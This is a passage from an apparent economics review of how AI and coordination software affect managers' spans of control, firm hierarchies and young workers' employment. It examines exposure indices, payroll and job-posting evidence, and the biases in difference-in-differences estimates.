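| Span of control | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| **Managers needed for 800 workers** | **60** | **120** |

The claims office needs 40 fewer managers. In the design agency, workers have also started using AI to produce more drafts, which their managers have to review before clients do. These reviews take more time than the managers save on coordination, so the agency needs 20 more managers. Reviewing drafts was not on the original task list, so the exposure score is the same for both.

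The cost of checking AI's work can narrow managers' spans of control, as in the model by Xu and colleagues. Farach's model has no such cost, so the number of managers can only fall, towards a limit set by the decisions that remain. In the claims office, this limit is 2.5% of 800, or 20 managers.

The claims office could also end up with more managers if it grew. If faster service brought in twice as many customers and the office hired twice as many workers, it would need 1,600 × 7.5% = 120 managers. The office would have to grow by 67% to keep its original 100 managers. The ILO brief notes that productivity gains can lower costs and expand demand, and that exposure measures leave this out.

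The example exaggerates the difference for clarity. With a fixed workforce, the number of managers rises if the new checking takes more time per worker than AI saves on coordination, which is 5% of a manager's time, or two hours of a 40-hour week. A time-use survey before and after adoption could measure this.

### Ranking and predicting

Defenders of exposure indices reply that critics who use such examples expect too much of the indices. Mouchel and colleagues define exposure as a signal of where AI could plausibly apply, and state that it is not a wage forecast or the share of an occupation that AI will automate. Lund and colleagues criticize how others use the scores but agree that the scores can show researchers where to look. On this view, an index succeeds if it puts occupations in roughly the right order.

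There is some evidence that the indices do this. Across 756 occupations, the 2023 benchmark and Mouchel and colleagues' newer index each have a rank correlation of about 0.70 with Anthropic's observed exposure, partly because Anthropic uses the 2023 labels as a filter. Project managers rank above general managers on both the 2023 full-credit score and Microsoft's index, and they have more exposed coordination at every tool credit. If a researcher can study only one occupation and wants a large effect of coordination software on each person's work, project managers are the better choice.

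The defence is weaker for the full set of indices, which rank occupations in different orders. An index whose scores fall with wages and one whose scores rise with wages can't both rank managers correctly. Lund and colleagues cite Frank and colleagues, who found that exposure scores from the past decade correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five accounted for 29.8% of the variation between occupations. Combining scores may help predict unemployment, but it would not supply the missing data on hierarchies, because each score describes occupations one at a time.

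People also use the scores to count the workers above a threshold or to estimate how much employment changes as exposure rises. These uses depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. In Mouchel and colleagues' tests, adding context about the job brought the spacing of the occupations closer to observed use but hardly changed their order. An index can therefore rank occupations well and still be a poor variable for a regression.

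Even a good exposure ranking doesn't show whether a firm will need more or fewer managers. The claims office and the design agency have the same exposure, but one needs 40 fewer managers and the other needs 20 more. To predict the difference, a researcher would need each manager's span of control, the time spent checking AI-assisted work and the size of the workforce. These data have to come from firms' own records, including work-management software that logs who asks whom for an update.

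## Observing hierarchies and adoption inside firms

Firms rarely publish who reports to whom or when they started using a piece of software. Researchers therefore reconstruct hierarchies from personnel records, surveys, occupation codes or online resumes, and often infer adoption from job advertisements.

### Four ways to see a hierarchy

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) compares the methods of sixteen earlier studies. The table groups the main approaches and adds the polls of managers that newspapers tend to quote.

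| Source | What the researcher sees | Typical coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | Each worker's job and often their supervisor | One firm | The firm may be unusual |
| Surveys | How many people a manager or chief executive says report to them | About 300 large US firms, or a sample of managers | Respondents count differently |
| Occupation codes in payroll data | Each worker's broad rank | Most firms in a country | At most four layers |
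| Online resumes | Job titles and moves between jobs | Thousands of US public firms | No reporting lines |

Researchers can measure spans of control exactly only with personnel records that list each worker's supervisor, by counting how many workers share a supervisor each month. Even these records can leave out contractors and AI agents.

Survey answers are less exact. A store manager with four department heads who each lead ten people might answer 4 or 44 when asked how many people they manage. The result also depends on whether the survey asks managers or workers. Suppose a firm has four managers, who lead 5, 5, 5 and 33 people. A survey of the managers would give an average of 12 direct reports, but a survey of the workers about their bosses would give about 24, because most of the workers report to the last manager.

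Occupation codes cover far more firms, but they have too few grades to distinguish more than four layers. This is true of the codes that Caliendo and colleagues used for France and those that others used for Germany, Portugal, Denmark and Sweden. A company that cut its hierarchy from nine layers to eight would probably look unchanged.

### What the figures on wider spans measure

Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *The megamanager era*, reported that the average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly twice as many as in 2013. The article credits the figure to the Bureau of Labor Statistics but also describes it as part of a series that Gallup began in 2013. The figure matches Harter's Gallup average of 12.1 for 2025, so Gallup is almost certainly the original source, and the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

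Gallup's average number of direct reports per manager rose by 1.2 in a single year, but the median did not move, so a few very large teams probably account for the change. If one manager in twenty went from 50 direct reports to 74, the average would rise by 1.2 without moving the median. The same would happen if a few more managers counted everyone below them instead of only their direct reports. If every team had grown in proportion, firms would have needed 10% fewer managers for the same workforce, which should be easy to see in employment statistics.

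Lichtenberg also writes that companies have spent three years thinning out middle management, but gives no count of the managers they laid off. The article cites a 2024 forecast by the research firm Gartner about companies using AI to remove management layers, and a new AI engineering division at Meta with 50 employees per manager. Lichtenberg treats AI as both the cause of the wider teams and the justification for them, without comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Cost-cutting alone could produce the same pattern, since removing a manager saves a salary whether or not software takes over the work.

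### Layers inferred from careers

Ewens and Giroud used online resumes to measure hierarchies at thousands of large US companies because they had no access to the companies' personnel records. Their method, which Huitfeldt, Kostøl, Nimczik and Weber had developed for Norway, assumes that people mostly move up when they change jobs within a firm.

Suppose the resumes from a shop chain show many sales associates becoming shift leads or department leads, and many leads becoming store managers. Moves between the two lead jobs are equally common in each direction. The algorithm searches for the ranking of jobs under which the most moves are promotions. It puts associates at the bottom and store managers at the top. The two lead jobs can swap places without changing the number of promotions, so each has an average rank of 2.5 and an uncertain position. A clustering step then groups jobs with similar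 ranks into layers, using the uncertainty to decide how many layers there are, and finds three for the shop chain.

Before this step, Ewens and Giroud cleaned up the job titles, since employees at the average firm described their jobs in more than 1,000 different ways. They then analysed only the largest group of connected jobs in each firm. At the median firm, this group contains 73% of the recorded years of work.

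The October 2025 version of Ewens and Giroud's paper covers 3,128 public firms and about 7 million employees. The average firm has 9.5 layers, which they round to ten, and the median firm has eight. Another version, probably a later revision, covers 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees and reports an average of six layers. The estimated number of layers therefore depends heavily on the data and on how the researchers process them. Comparisons between firms measured with the same procedure are more credible than the estimates themselves.

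Some checks support the method. At the investment bank Jefferies, the algorithm ranked analysts, associates, directors and presidents in the right order. But it placed analysts in layer 1 and associates in layer 8, because many jobs outside banking fell between them. When Ewens and Giroud included only the bankers, associates moved to layer 3.

These layers are steps on a career ladder, not necessarily levels of management. "Software engineer" and "data engineer" are among the most common titles in firms' top layers. An engineer who becomes a senior engineer may move up a layer without gaining any subordinates. If a coordination tool let every manager lead twice as many people but job titles and promotion paths stayed the same, this measure would not change.

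### The test of flattening after AI adoption

To test whether AI flattens firms, Ewens and Giroud estimated

log(layers) = b × AI share + firm effect + year effect + size effect

The AI share is the proportion of a firm's job postings that are for AI work. The firm effect limits the estimate to changes within each firm, and the year effect removes changes common to all firms. The data cover 1,491 firms for an average of less than four years each.

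The estimate of b is −0.61, with a standard error of 0.34. If a firm's AI share rose by five percentage points, it would have about 3% fewer layers, or a third of a layer fewer in a firm with eleven layers. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.28 to 0.06, so it includes zero. Three other measures of AI adoption also gave negative estimates that were significant only at the 10% level. They are weak confirmation because they all use the same postings and hierarchies.

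Only 18% of the firms changed their number of layers between 2016 and 2023, and three quarters of those changes were increases. The estimate therefore depends on a few hundred firms at most. It may mean that firms investing in AI added fewer layers than other firms, without removing any.

Competition could also explain the result. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf studied large US firms between 1986 and 1999. When trade liberalization exposed these firms to more competition, they removed positions between the chief executive and division managers and widened the chief executive's span of control. Ewens and Giroud likewise find flatter hierarchies at firms whose products face greater threats. A firm facing more competition might invest in AI and cut layers in the same year. The year effect can't control for this competition because it differs across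 firms.

### AI investment before chatbots

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, also combined resumes with job postings. As firms invested in AI, their share of junior workers rose, and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fell.

This evidence predates generative AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) describes a companion study by the same team as covering the 2010s, when firms mostly used AI for predictions such as forecasting demand. Those systems could not draft a status report or follow up on a late one, so they are a poor guide to what coordination tools do.

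The companion study also found that firms investing in AI grew faster, and that growth alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, including 150 middle managers, and hires 200 juniors to meet rising demand. The middle managers' share falls from 15% to 12.5%, even though none of them has left or lost work to AI. Firms that invested more in AI also had more highly educated and technical staff beforehand.

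### Software built for coordination

Collaborative work management software, such as Jira, Smartsheet and Clarizen, shows a team's tasks, deadlines and progress in one place, so colleagues can see what is holding up a project without asking their manager. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, published in Management Science, tracks 3,017 public firms from 2010 to 2019, as this software spread. Of the studies in this group, it provides the most direct evidence on coordination tools, although the tools had no AI agents.

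The researchers distinguish between software that helps managers supervise more people and software that reduces how much supervision subordinates need. In the previous section's formula for a manager's load, the first cuts the time per question (b) and the second cuts the number of questions (a). Either lets a firm operate with fewer managers, but only the second should reliably move decisions from managers to their subordinates, so the researchers also looked for signs of that shift.

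A firm counted as an adopter from the first year in which one of its job postings listed any of the three products as a required skill. By this rule, 106 firms had adopted by 2010 and 1,251 by 2019. The postings identified 93% of the adopters in a separate database of the technologies firms use on their websites. But the rule is crude, because one advertisement for a Jira specialist counts the same as a rollout to every employee, and a posting may appear years after a team began using the product.

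The main outcome is managerial intensity, the number of managers divided by the number of employees. Revelio Labs, a data company, sorts the jobs on people's online profiles into four seniority levels, and the researchers counted the top two as managers. This leaves out first-line supervisors, who do much of the everyday coordination. Managerial intensity also doesn't measure how many layers a firm has. For example, two firms could each have ten people, five of them managers. In one, a chief executive leads four managers, who supervise the five workers between them. In the other, the five managers form a chain and the lowest leads all five workers. Managerial intensity is 50% in both, but the first firm has three layers and the second has six.

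The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at adopters with the change at similar firms that did not adopt. If managers fell from 26.0% to 24.4% of employees at an adopter and from 25.0% to 24.2% at its comparison firms, the estimate would be −1.6 − (−0.8) = −0.8 percentage points. The researchers matched each adopter with firms in the same industry that never adopted during the decade, based on size, age, profitability and number of business lines. They followed both groups for up to four years before and after adoption. Matching left 622 adopters and 941 other firms.

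Managerial intensity fell by 0.81 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, or 3.2% of its 25.2% average. In a firm of 10,000 people, that means about 81 fewer managers. Before adoption, managerial intensity had moved in parallel in the two groups of firms. The fall was larger in services (1.3 points) than in manufacturing (0.5 points).

Few adopters seem to have lowered their share of managers by shrinking. Relative to other firms, their number of managers rose by 4% and their number of other employees by 20%, although more managers also left.

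### Did subordinates need less supervision?

After adoption, advertisements for jobs below management contained 5.2% more words associated with working independently and 7.2% more social skills such as teamwork and negotiation. The researchers take this to mean that employees were settling more matters among themselves. Workers they surveyed mostly saw the software as helping people manage themselves, and less as helping managers supervise.

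This fits their explanation, but job postings are weak evidence of who makes decisions. Words such as "autonomy" and "collaboration" were also fashionable in the 2010s, when many firms adopted agile methods, which organize projects around small, self-organizing teams. When the researchers controlled for agile methods, cloud computing, company culture and several other factors, the increase in social skills shrank by more than 40% and was significant only at the 10% level. The increase in words about independence shrank by a fifth and stayed significant.

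### How much the 3.2% depends on the counting

The researchers repeated the main estimate with other measures and describe the results as robust. Every estimate is negative, but the sizes vary a lot.

| Measure | Change after adoption, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.8 |
| Total employees counted from online profiles instead of company accounts | −0.2 |
| Second-lowest seniority level also counted as managers | −1.7 |
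| Newer version of the seniority classification | −1.2 |
| Managers divided by non-managers | −6.6 |
| Adoption predicted from adoption by the firm's peers | −6.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The main estimate counts managers from online profiles but takes total employees from company accounts, so measured intensity can fall when a firm expands in places where few people have profiles. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 2,500 of them managers, and opens a foreign site with 330 people, 83 of them managers. If nobody at the new site has a profile, measured intensity drops from 25.0% to 24.2%, while the true figure stays at 25%. Counting both managers and employees from profiles avoids this mismatch, but the effect is then a quarter as large and significant only at the 10% level.

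The estimate in the last row, by contrast, seems too large. Using peers' adoption is meant to remove the influence of a firm's own reasons for buying the software, but a project-tracking tool is unlikely to cause a fall of six points, more than seven times the main estimate. More likely, peers adopt when the whole industry is changing in ways that also reduce the need for managers.

Cost-cutting is also a possible cause, since a firm that decides to run with fewer managers might buy the software to compensate. Parallel trends before adoption don't rule this out if the firm made both decisions in the same year. Adopting Tableau, a charting program that does little for collaboration, had no effect on managerial intensity, which counts against general modernization as the explanation. The researchers conclude that they can't be confident the estimates are causal, because firms choose whether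 to adopt.

### Finding firms that adopt generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 281,111 US firms up to March 2025, also with data from Revelio. They looked for "GenAI integrators", workers whom a firm hires to build generative AI into its own operations. They searched 198.8 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to remove postings that only mentioned the technology, which left 131,845 for integrator roles. They count a firm with at least one of these postings as an adopter.

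This gives 10,433 adopters, or 3.7% of the firms and 16% of the jobs. As a check, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched what employees wrote about their own jobs. After ChatGPT's release, mentions of generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms, from a base of about 3%. The method misses firms whose staff use chatbots on their own initiative, and firms that buy a finished product without hiring anyone to install it. For example, it would often miss a firm that bought a scheduling agent from a software company.

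From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment kept rising on its earlier trend. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, and fewer juniors than before left or lost their jobs.

Before junior employment fell, juniors made up about 41% of staff at adopters, so a firm with 100 employees had 41 juniors and 59 seniors. A 9% cut leaves 37 juniors, and the number of juniors per senior falls from 0.69 to 0.63. If the seniors include the juniors' managers, and their number stays the same, spans of control narrow. That would fit the model by Xu and colleagues but not Farach's.

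We can't yet settle this with the data, because "senior" covers everyone from associate upwards, and many associates manage nobody. Babina and colleagues, who studied earlier forms of AI, found that juniors' share of the workforce rose, while Hosseini and Lichtinger, who studied generative AI, found that it fell. This is a reason not to combine the two kinds of AI in one study.

### Interest rates and different firms

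The fall in junior jobs began in the first quarter of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release but also after a steep rise in interest rates and a hiring boom in technology. Adopters already differed from other firms in size and industry. They averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and 52% were in information or professional services, compared with 22% of the others.

When Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and allowed each industry to have its own trend for each group, the fall was still about 9%. They also found no sign that junior employment at adopters responds more strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy. This makes interest rates a less likely explanation, but a firm that had hired too many juniors during the boom could still have stopped hiring regardless of interest rates.

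The timing of the fall in junior employment is also hard to explain. About 30 new adopters appeared each month until early 2023, so about 95% of adopters had not yet advertised for an integrator when the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. They also measured time from each firm's first integrator posting. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the posting and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no difference in the two years before.

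*Skill Deprioritization*, another study of job postings, comes closer to measuring coordination. It reports that advertisements asking for coordination skills fell by 21.3% at more exposed firms in the year after ChatGPT's release, but it assigns exposure by industry and does not observe spans of control.

The most useful next step for a study of managers would be to split the senior group in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. Revelio's newer seven-level scale has separate levels for associates, managers, directors and executives. Researchers could use it to check whether the number of managers per junior rose after a firm posted its first integrator job and, if so, whether that was because firms kept their managers or because they stopped hiring the people those managers used to lead.

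## Estimating effects from exposure scores

Few researchers have data on which firms use which AI tools, but exposure scores exist for nearly every occupation. Most studies of AI and employment therefore use the scores in place of adoption data. They treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start of an experiment and compare later outcomes for occupations with high and low scores.

### The basic comparison

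In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this comparison with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and the latest update runs to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by half-credit score, using GPT-4's labels, and found the largest differences among workers aged 22 to 25. In the table, employment in November 2022 equals 100.

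| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 | +10% |

If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, their employment would have reached 110 instead of 89. The shortfall is 1 − 89/110 = 19%.

The usual regression makes the same comparison across many occupations and months:

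log(employment) = b × exposure × after + occupation effect + month effect + error

"After" is 0 until ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. The occupation effect removes lasting differences between jobs, and the month effect removes changes common to all of them. If exposure is 1 for the more exposed jobs and 0 for the rest, b is ln(0.89) − ln(1.10) = −0.21, which corresponds to the same 19%. Researchers can also use the score itself as exposure. If the two groups had average scores of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, b would be −0.21 / 0.3 = −0.7, so a job scoring 0.1 higher would have about 7% fewer young workers than it otherwise would.

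### Four assumptions

To read b as the effect of AI, we have to assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI, employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate. If the exposed jobs would have grown by only 4% without AI, the true loss would be 1 − 89/104 = 14%.

This is most likely to fail if another shock hits exposed jobs harder than others. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. Both changes mostly affected office jobs, which also have high exposure scores. The four numbers in the table would look the same whether AI, interest rates or the end of the hiring boom had caused the gap.

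The regression also assumes a comparable dose: two jobs with the same score receive the same amount of AI. Suppose a chatbot alone could halve the time for half of a clerk's tasks and none of the others, while AI could halve the time for all of an operations manager's tasks, but only with extra software. Both jobs have a half-credit score of 0.5. In 2023, when most firms had only chatbots, AI could help with half of the clerk's tasks and none of the manager's. Once a firm installs the software, AI can help with all of the manager's tasks and still only half of the clerk's. The regression uses the same value of b for both jobs in both periods.

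Firms also change how exposed their jobs are. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) rates the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. It attributes 52% of the decline in the average posting's exposure since the third quarter of 2023 to firms hiring for less exposed jobs, 39% to firms changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to the interaction of the two. A fixed occupation score misses the changes within jobs, even though a firm that removes the exposed tasks from a job may employ just as many people in it.

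Finally, the design assumes no spillovers, meaning that AI does not change employment in the comparison jobs. Per 100 young workers in the payroll data, exposed jobs lost about six workers and less exposed jobs gained about four. If those four would have gone into exposed jobs without AI, the less exposed jobs would not have grown, and the true loss in the exposed jobs would be 11% instead of 19%. However, employment in the less exposed jobs grew by 5–16% in every age group, with no clear order by age, which is some evidence that young workers did not crowd into them.

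### What the payroll data show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Workers over 30 had no gap comparable to the youngest workers' gap. The gap for young workers came from less hiring, since they left exposed jobs no more often than before.

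They also used Anthropic's usage data to separate two kinds of exposure. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in use where people hand work over to Claude, but it showed no such pattern for use where people work with Claude. This is stronger evidence that AI is a cause than the overall gap is, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use Claude.

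The gap is smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew about 2 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP payroll data over the same years was 13 points. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at about 21 and 23 points. But in education, health and public administration, the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster. Young people may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which would be another spillover. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which may account for some of the difference.

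Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not estimates of what AI caused. News reports of the 19% figure often leave this out.

### The dispute over trends before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, object that the timing is wrong. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups, of which computing is the most exposed and construction the least. Workers in highly exposed groups normally have a much lower risk. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters after 2022.

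They then tested the role of interest rates directly. In a regression without interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed jobs rose strongly after ChatGPT's release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the extra effect after the release was no longer significant and added almost nothing to the fit. They do not claim that interest rates are the cause, because other things changed at about the same time. The hiring boom ended, and since 2022 a US tax rule known as Section 174 had required firms to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years.

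Unemployment claims miss some of these people, though, because someone who never got a first job usually can't claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline came through reduced hiring, so Frank and colleagues also studied the online profiles of 10.6 million people. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier graduates had, and this decline also began before ChatGPT's release. But they also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the market for new graduates had weakened more broadly.

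Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. In their data, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment then fell another 17 points by June 2026. They argue that if the fall were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level.

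That is a good argument against a temporary boom, but a weaker one against a lasting decline. The first 13-point fall took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month. At that pace, the next 43 months would have brought a further 19 points, slightly more than the actual fall. The disagreement is therefore about whether the decline before November 2022 was a correction, which should have ended, or the start of a trend with another cause, such as remote work making junior staff harder to train. Data from before 2022 can't settle this. Frank and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT's release is an arbitrary starting date, because AI was improving before it and has improved faster since.

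### Controlling for interest rates and for firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the point about interest rates by adding a measure of each occupation's sensitivity to them. The gap between the most and least exposed groups of jobs stayed at 18 points. They acknowledge that the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence for their view, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

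Their other reply is to compare jobs within the same firm. Suppose a software company has 90 young workers in exposed jobs and 10 in other jobs, and high interest rates make it cut 10% of both. A hospital has 10 in exposed jobs and 90 in others, and grows both by 10%. Across the two employers, exposed jobs go from 100 to 92 and the rest from 100 to 108, so exposure appears to cost 15% of jobs. Inside each employer, though, the two kinds of job changed by the same percentage. Firm-by-time controls remove the false effect by giving every firm its own level in every month:

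log(expected employment) = b(group, month) + firm-by-group effect + firm-by-month effect

The effect is smaller with these controls but still there. By June 2026, young employment was about 7% lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and about 11% lower in the second most exposed group. The estimate for the most exposed group is fragile. In the August 2025 version, which used stricter rules about which firms to include, the gap was 11.7 log points (about 11%). Under the same rules, the updated data give a gap of 5.3 log points, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group hardly changed between the two versions.

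Education is the most important control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. They say that something other than AI may have hurt the market for graduates, or that AI may be best at replacing what colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. Frank and colleagues think the drop points to a problem in the market for new graduates.

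### Exposure that grows with each generation of AI

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, revised in November 2026, avoid relying on a single release date. They scored every occupation at four stages of technology: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. Three language models rated about 99,000 parts of O*NET's tasks, and the score for a task is

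task score = (time saved + share AI could finish alone + share where people have no advantage) / 3

with each part measured from 0 to 100. If AI could save 60% of the time on staff schedules, finish 40% of the work alone, and people kept an advantage on 30% of it, the score would be (60 + 40 + 70) / 3 = 57. The average occupation's score rose from 12 before generative AI to 45 with agents.

They then related the change in each occupation's employment in the government's monthly household survey to the rise in its score:

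three-year change in log employment = b × rise in exposure + workforce mix + period effect + error

The workforce mix includes the age, education, sex, race and region of an occupation's workers. Occupations whose exposure rose more had no statistically significant fall in total employment, but they did have a significant fall in the number of workers under 30. The table gives the estimate for workers under 30 in log points, which are close to percentages, per standard deviation of the rise in exposure. A standard deviation is roughly the difference between the average office job and the average computing job.

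| Comparison | Change in workers under 30 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 to 2021–22, before ChatGPT | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −4.4 | 1.9 |
| First half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | −8.2 | 1.9 |
| Same period, only within broad occupation groups | −9.7 | 3.3 |
| Same period, controlling for remote work and its growth | −4.7 | 2.8 |

The estimate before ChatGPT is close to zero, which Dominski and colleagues count in favour of their design. But this estimate is a weak test of the objection from Frank and colleagues. If exposed jobs boomed in 2020 and had returned to their old level by late 2022, comparing 2018–19 with 2021–22 would show little change, even though the decline had already begun.

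The size of the effect depends heavily on two quarters. For the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, the estimate was −3.2, with a standard error of 2.7. One quarter later it was −8.2. The change may reflect the arrival of AI agents, but two quarters are too few to separate their effect from that of other events in early 2026.

The results also conflict with the idea that the weak job market for graduates explains the decline. The number of young workers without a degree fell by 9.8 log points, compared with 2.9 for young graduates, although the estimate for graduates is too imprecise to show that the two groups differ. Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimate for workers under 30, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computing jobs, which had the largest rise in exposure, account for only 2%.

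About two fifths of the estimate comes from occupations where exposure rose less than average, such as nursing. Hospitals hired more young people while AI's ability to do nursing changed little, and this counts in the regression as evidence that exposure reduces employment elsewhere. If hospitals were growing for other reasons, such as an ageing population, part of the result has nothing to do with AI. Leaving out each broad occupation group in turn gives estimates between −6.2 and −9.0, so no single group produces the whole result.

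### Studies that find no effect

Denmark allows a more direct comparison because researchers there can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, with records up to December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or for workplaces, and their estimates rule out effects above 2%. In *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, they report that this holds even for heavy users, early adopters and early-career jobs.

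The Danish data measure adoption, so they don't rely on the weak link between exposure and use. But the records end before AI agents spread, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones. A job can also change with little effect on pay or hours. For example, a manager could spend half as much time chasing updates but work the same hours for the same pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers created new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and that some adopters moved to better-paid occupations.

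The best-known null result in the United States comes from Eckhardt and Goldschlag at the Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute in Washington. They found in the household survey that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. This can be true even if firms stopped hiring young people, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. School leavers whom a call centre would otherwise have hired don't count as unemployed call-centre workers, because they never worked in one. In the same survey, Dominski and colleagues found fewer young workers in exposed occupations and no rise in their unemployment rate.

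The null result for unemployment is therefore evidence against mass layoffs, but it provides little evidence about hiring. It also agrees with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own finding that total employment in exposed jobs has not collapsed.

### How errors in the index can reverse the result

All of these comparisons depend on the exposure scores. Random errors in a score usually move b towards zero. Errors that are larger for some types of job can give b the wrong sign.

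Suppose AI reduces employment by 1% for every 0.1 of true exposure, and new branches also raise managers' employment by 6%. In the table, index A measures exposure correctly. Index B overstates managers' exposure by counting software they don't have, and understates clerks' exposure.

| Job | Change in employment | Index A (correct) | Index B (biased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −8% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
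| Cooks | −2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Managers | −4% + 6% = +2% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With index A, a line fitted through the three jobs gives a 1.2% fall in employment per 0.1 increase in exposure, which is close to the true effect. With index B, it gives a 0.7% rise. Index B is biased and gives the growing occupation the highest exposure score, so the regression attributes the employment growth from new branches to AI.

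For scores built from chatbot logs, which overrepresent some occupations, Yin and Ogut derive a formula for the error:

measured b = true b × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Here λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by 1, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. With λ = 1 and κ = 4, the regression estimate is 80% of the true effect. With λ = −0.2 and the same κ, the estimate is −69% of the true effect, so a loss of jobs looks like a gain. A negative λ seems unlikely across the whole economy, but it could occur in a sample of managers if those with the most exposed work use another company's AI.

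The formula assumes that the remaining error is unrelated to anything else that changes employment. In the example with three jobs, λ is positive (about 0.29), but the sign still reverses because the index overrates the one occupation that was growing for another reason.

Changing the AI model that rates the tasks can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, estimated the same regression with scores from three models. The estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold, and the estimated effect across US counties went from significantly negative to slightly positive.

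In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) used nine models to score British jobs for AI exposure and estimated how advertised vacancies changed after 2022. With all nine sets of scores, the estimated fall was larger in more exposed occupations. When they allowed vacancies for jobs that people can do from home to follow their own path over time, seven of the nine estimates became significantly positive and the other two were slightly negative.

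The nine models' scores agreed mainly in rating office work as exposed, which is also the work people can do from home. Once the regression controls for whether work can be done from home, much of the remaining variation in the scores comes from differences between models, which account for 98% of the uncertainty in the estimate. The estimated effect on pay was negative with all nine models, but it continued a trend from before ChatGPT. A study limited to managers has a similar problem, because managers all do office work to a similar degree.

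### Managers in the comparison group

The assumption of no spillovers fails by design for coordination tools, because one person's use of the tool changes how much of another person's time the work takes. In the firm described at the start, 400 workers need 50 managers, and an AI assistant that answers half of the workers' questions reduces the need to 25 managers. Suppose the workers are help desk staff with high exposure scores and their supervisors have low scores. A second firm, a warehouse, has low scores for all its staff and no assistant.

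| Job | Exposure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk staff | High | 400 | 400 |
| Help desk supervisors | Low | 50 | 25 |
| Warehouse staff | Low | 400 | 400 |
| Warehouse supervisors | Low | 50 | 50 |

Employment in the high-exposure job stays the same, while employment in the low-exposure jobs falls from 500 to 475, or 5%. The assistant removed 25 jobs and created none, but because all the losses were in the comparison group, the standard comparison implies that AI raised employment in exposed jobs by about 5% relative to the others.

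Firm-by-time controls make this worse. They limit the comparison to jobs within the same firm, and only the first firm has jobs in both exposure groups. The number of help desk staff there is unchanged and the number of their supervisors has fallen by half, so employment in exposed jobs now appears to have doubled relative to the others. These controls answer the objection about interest rates, but only by comparing workers with their own managers, the people most affected by the workers' tools.

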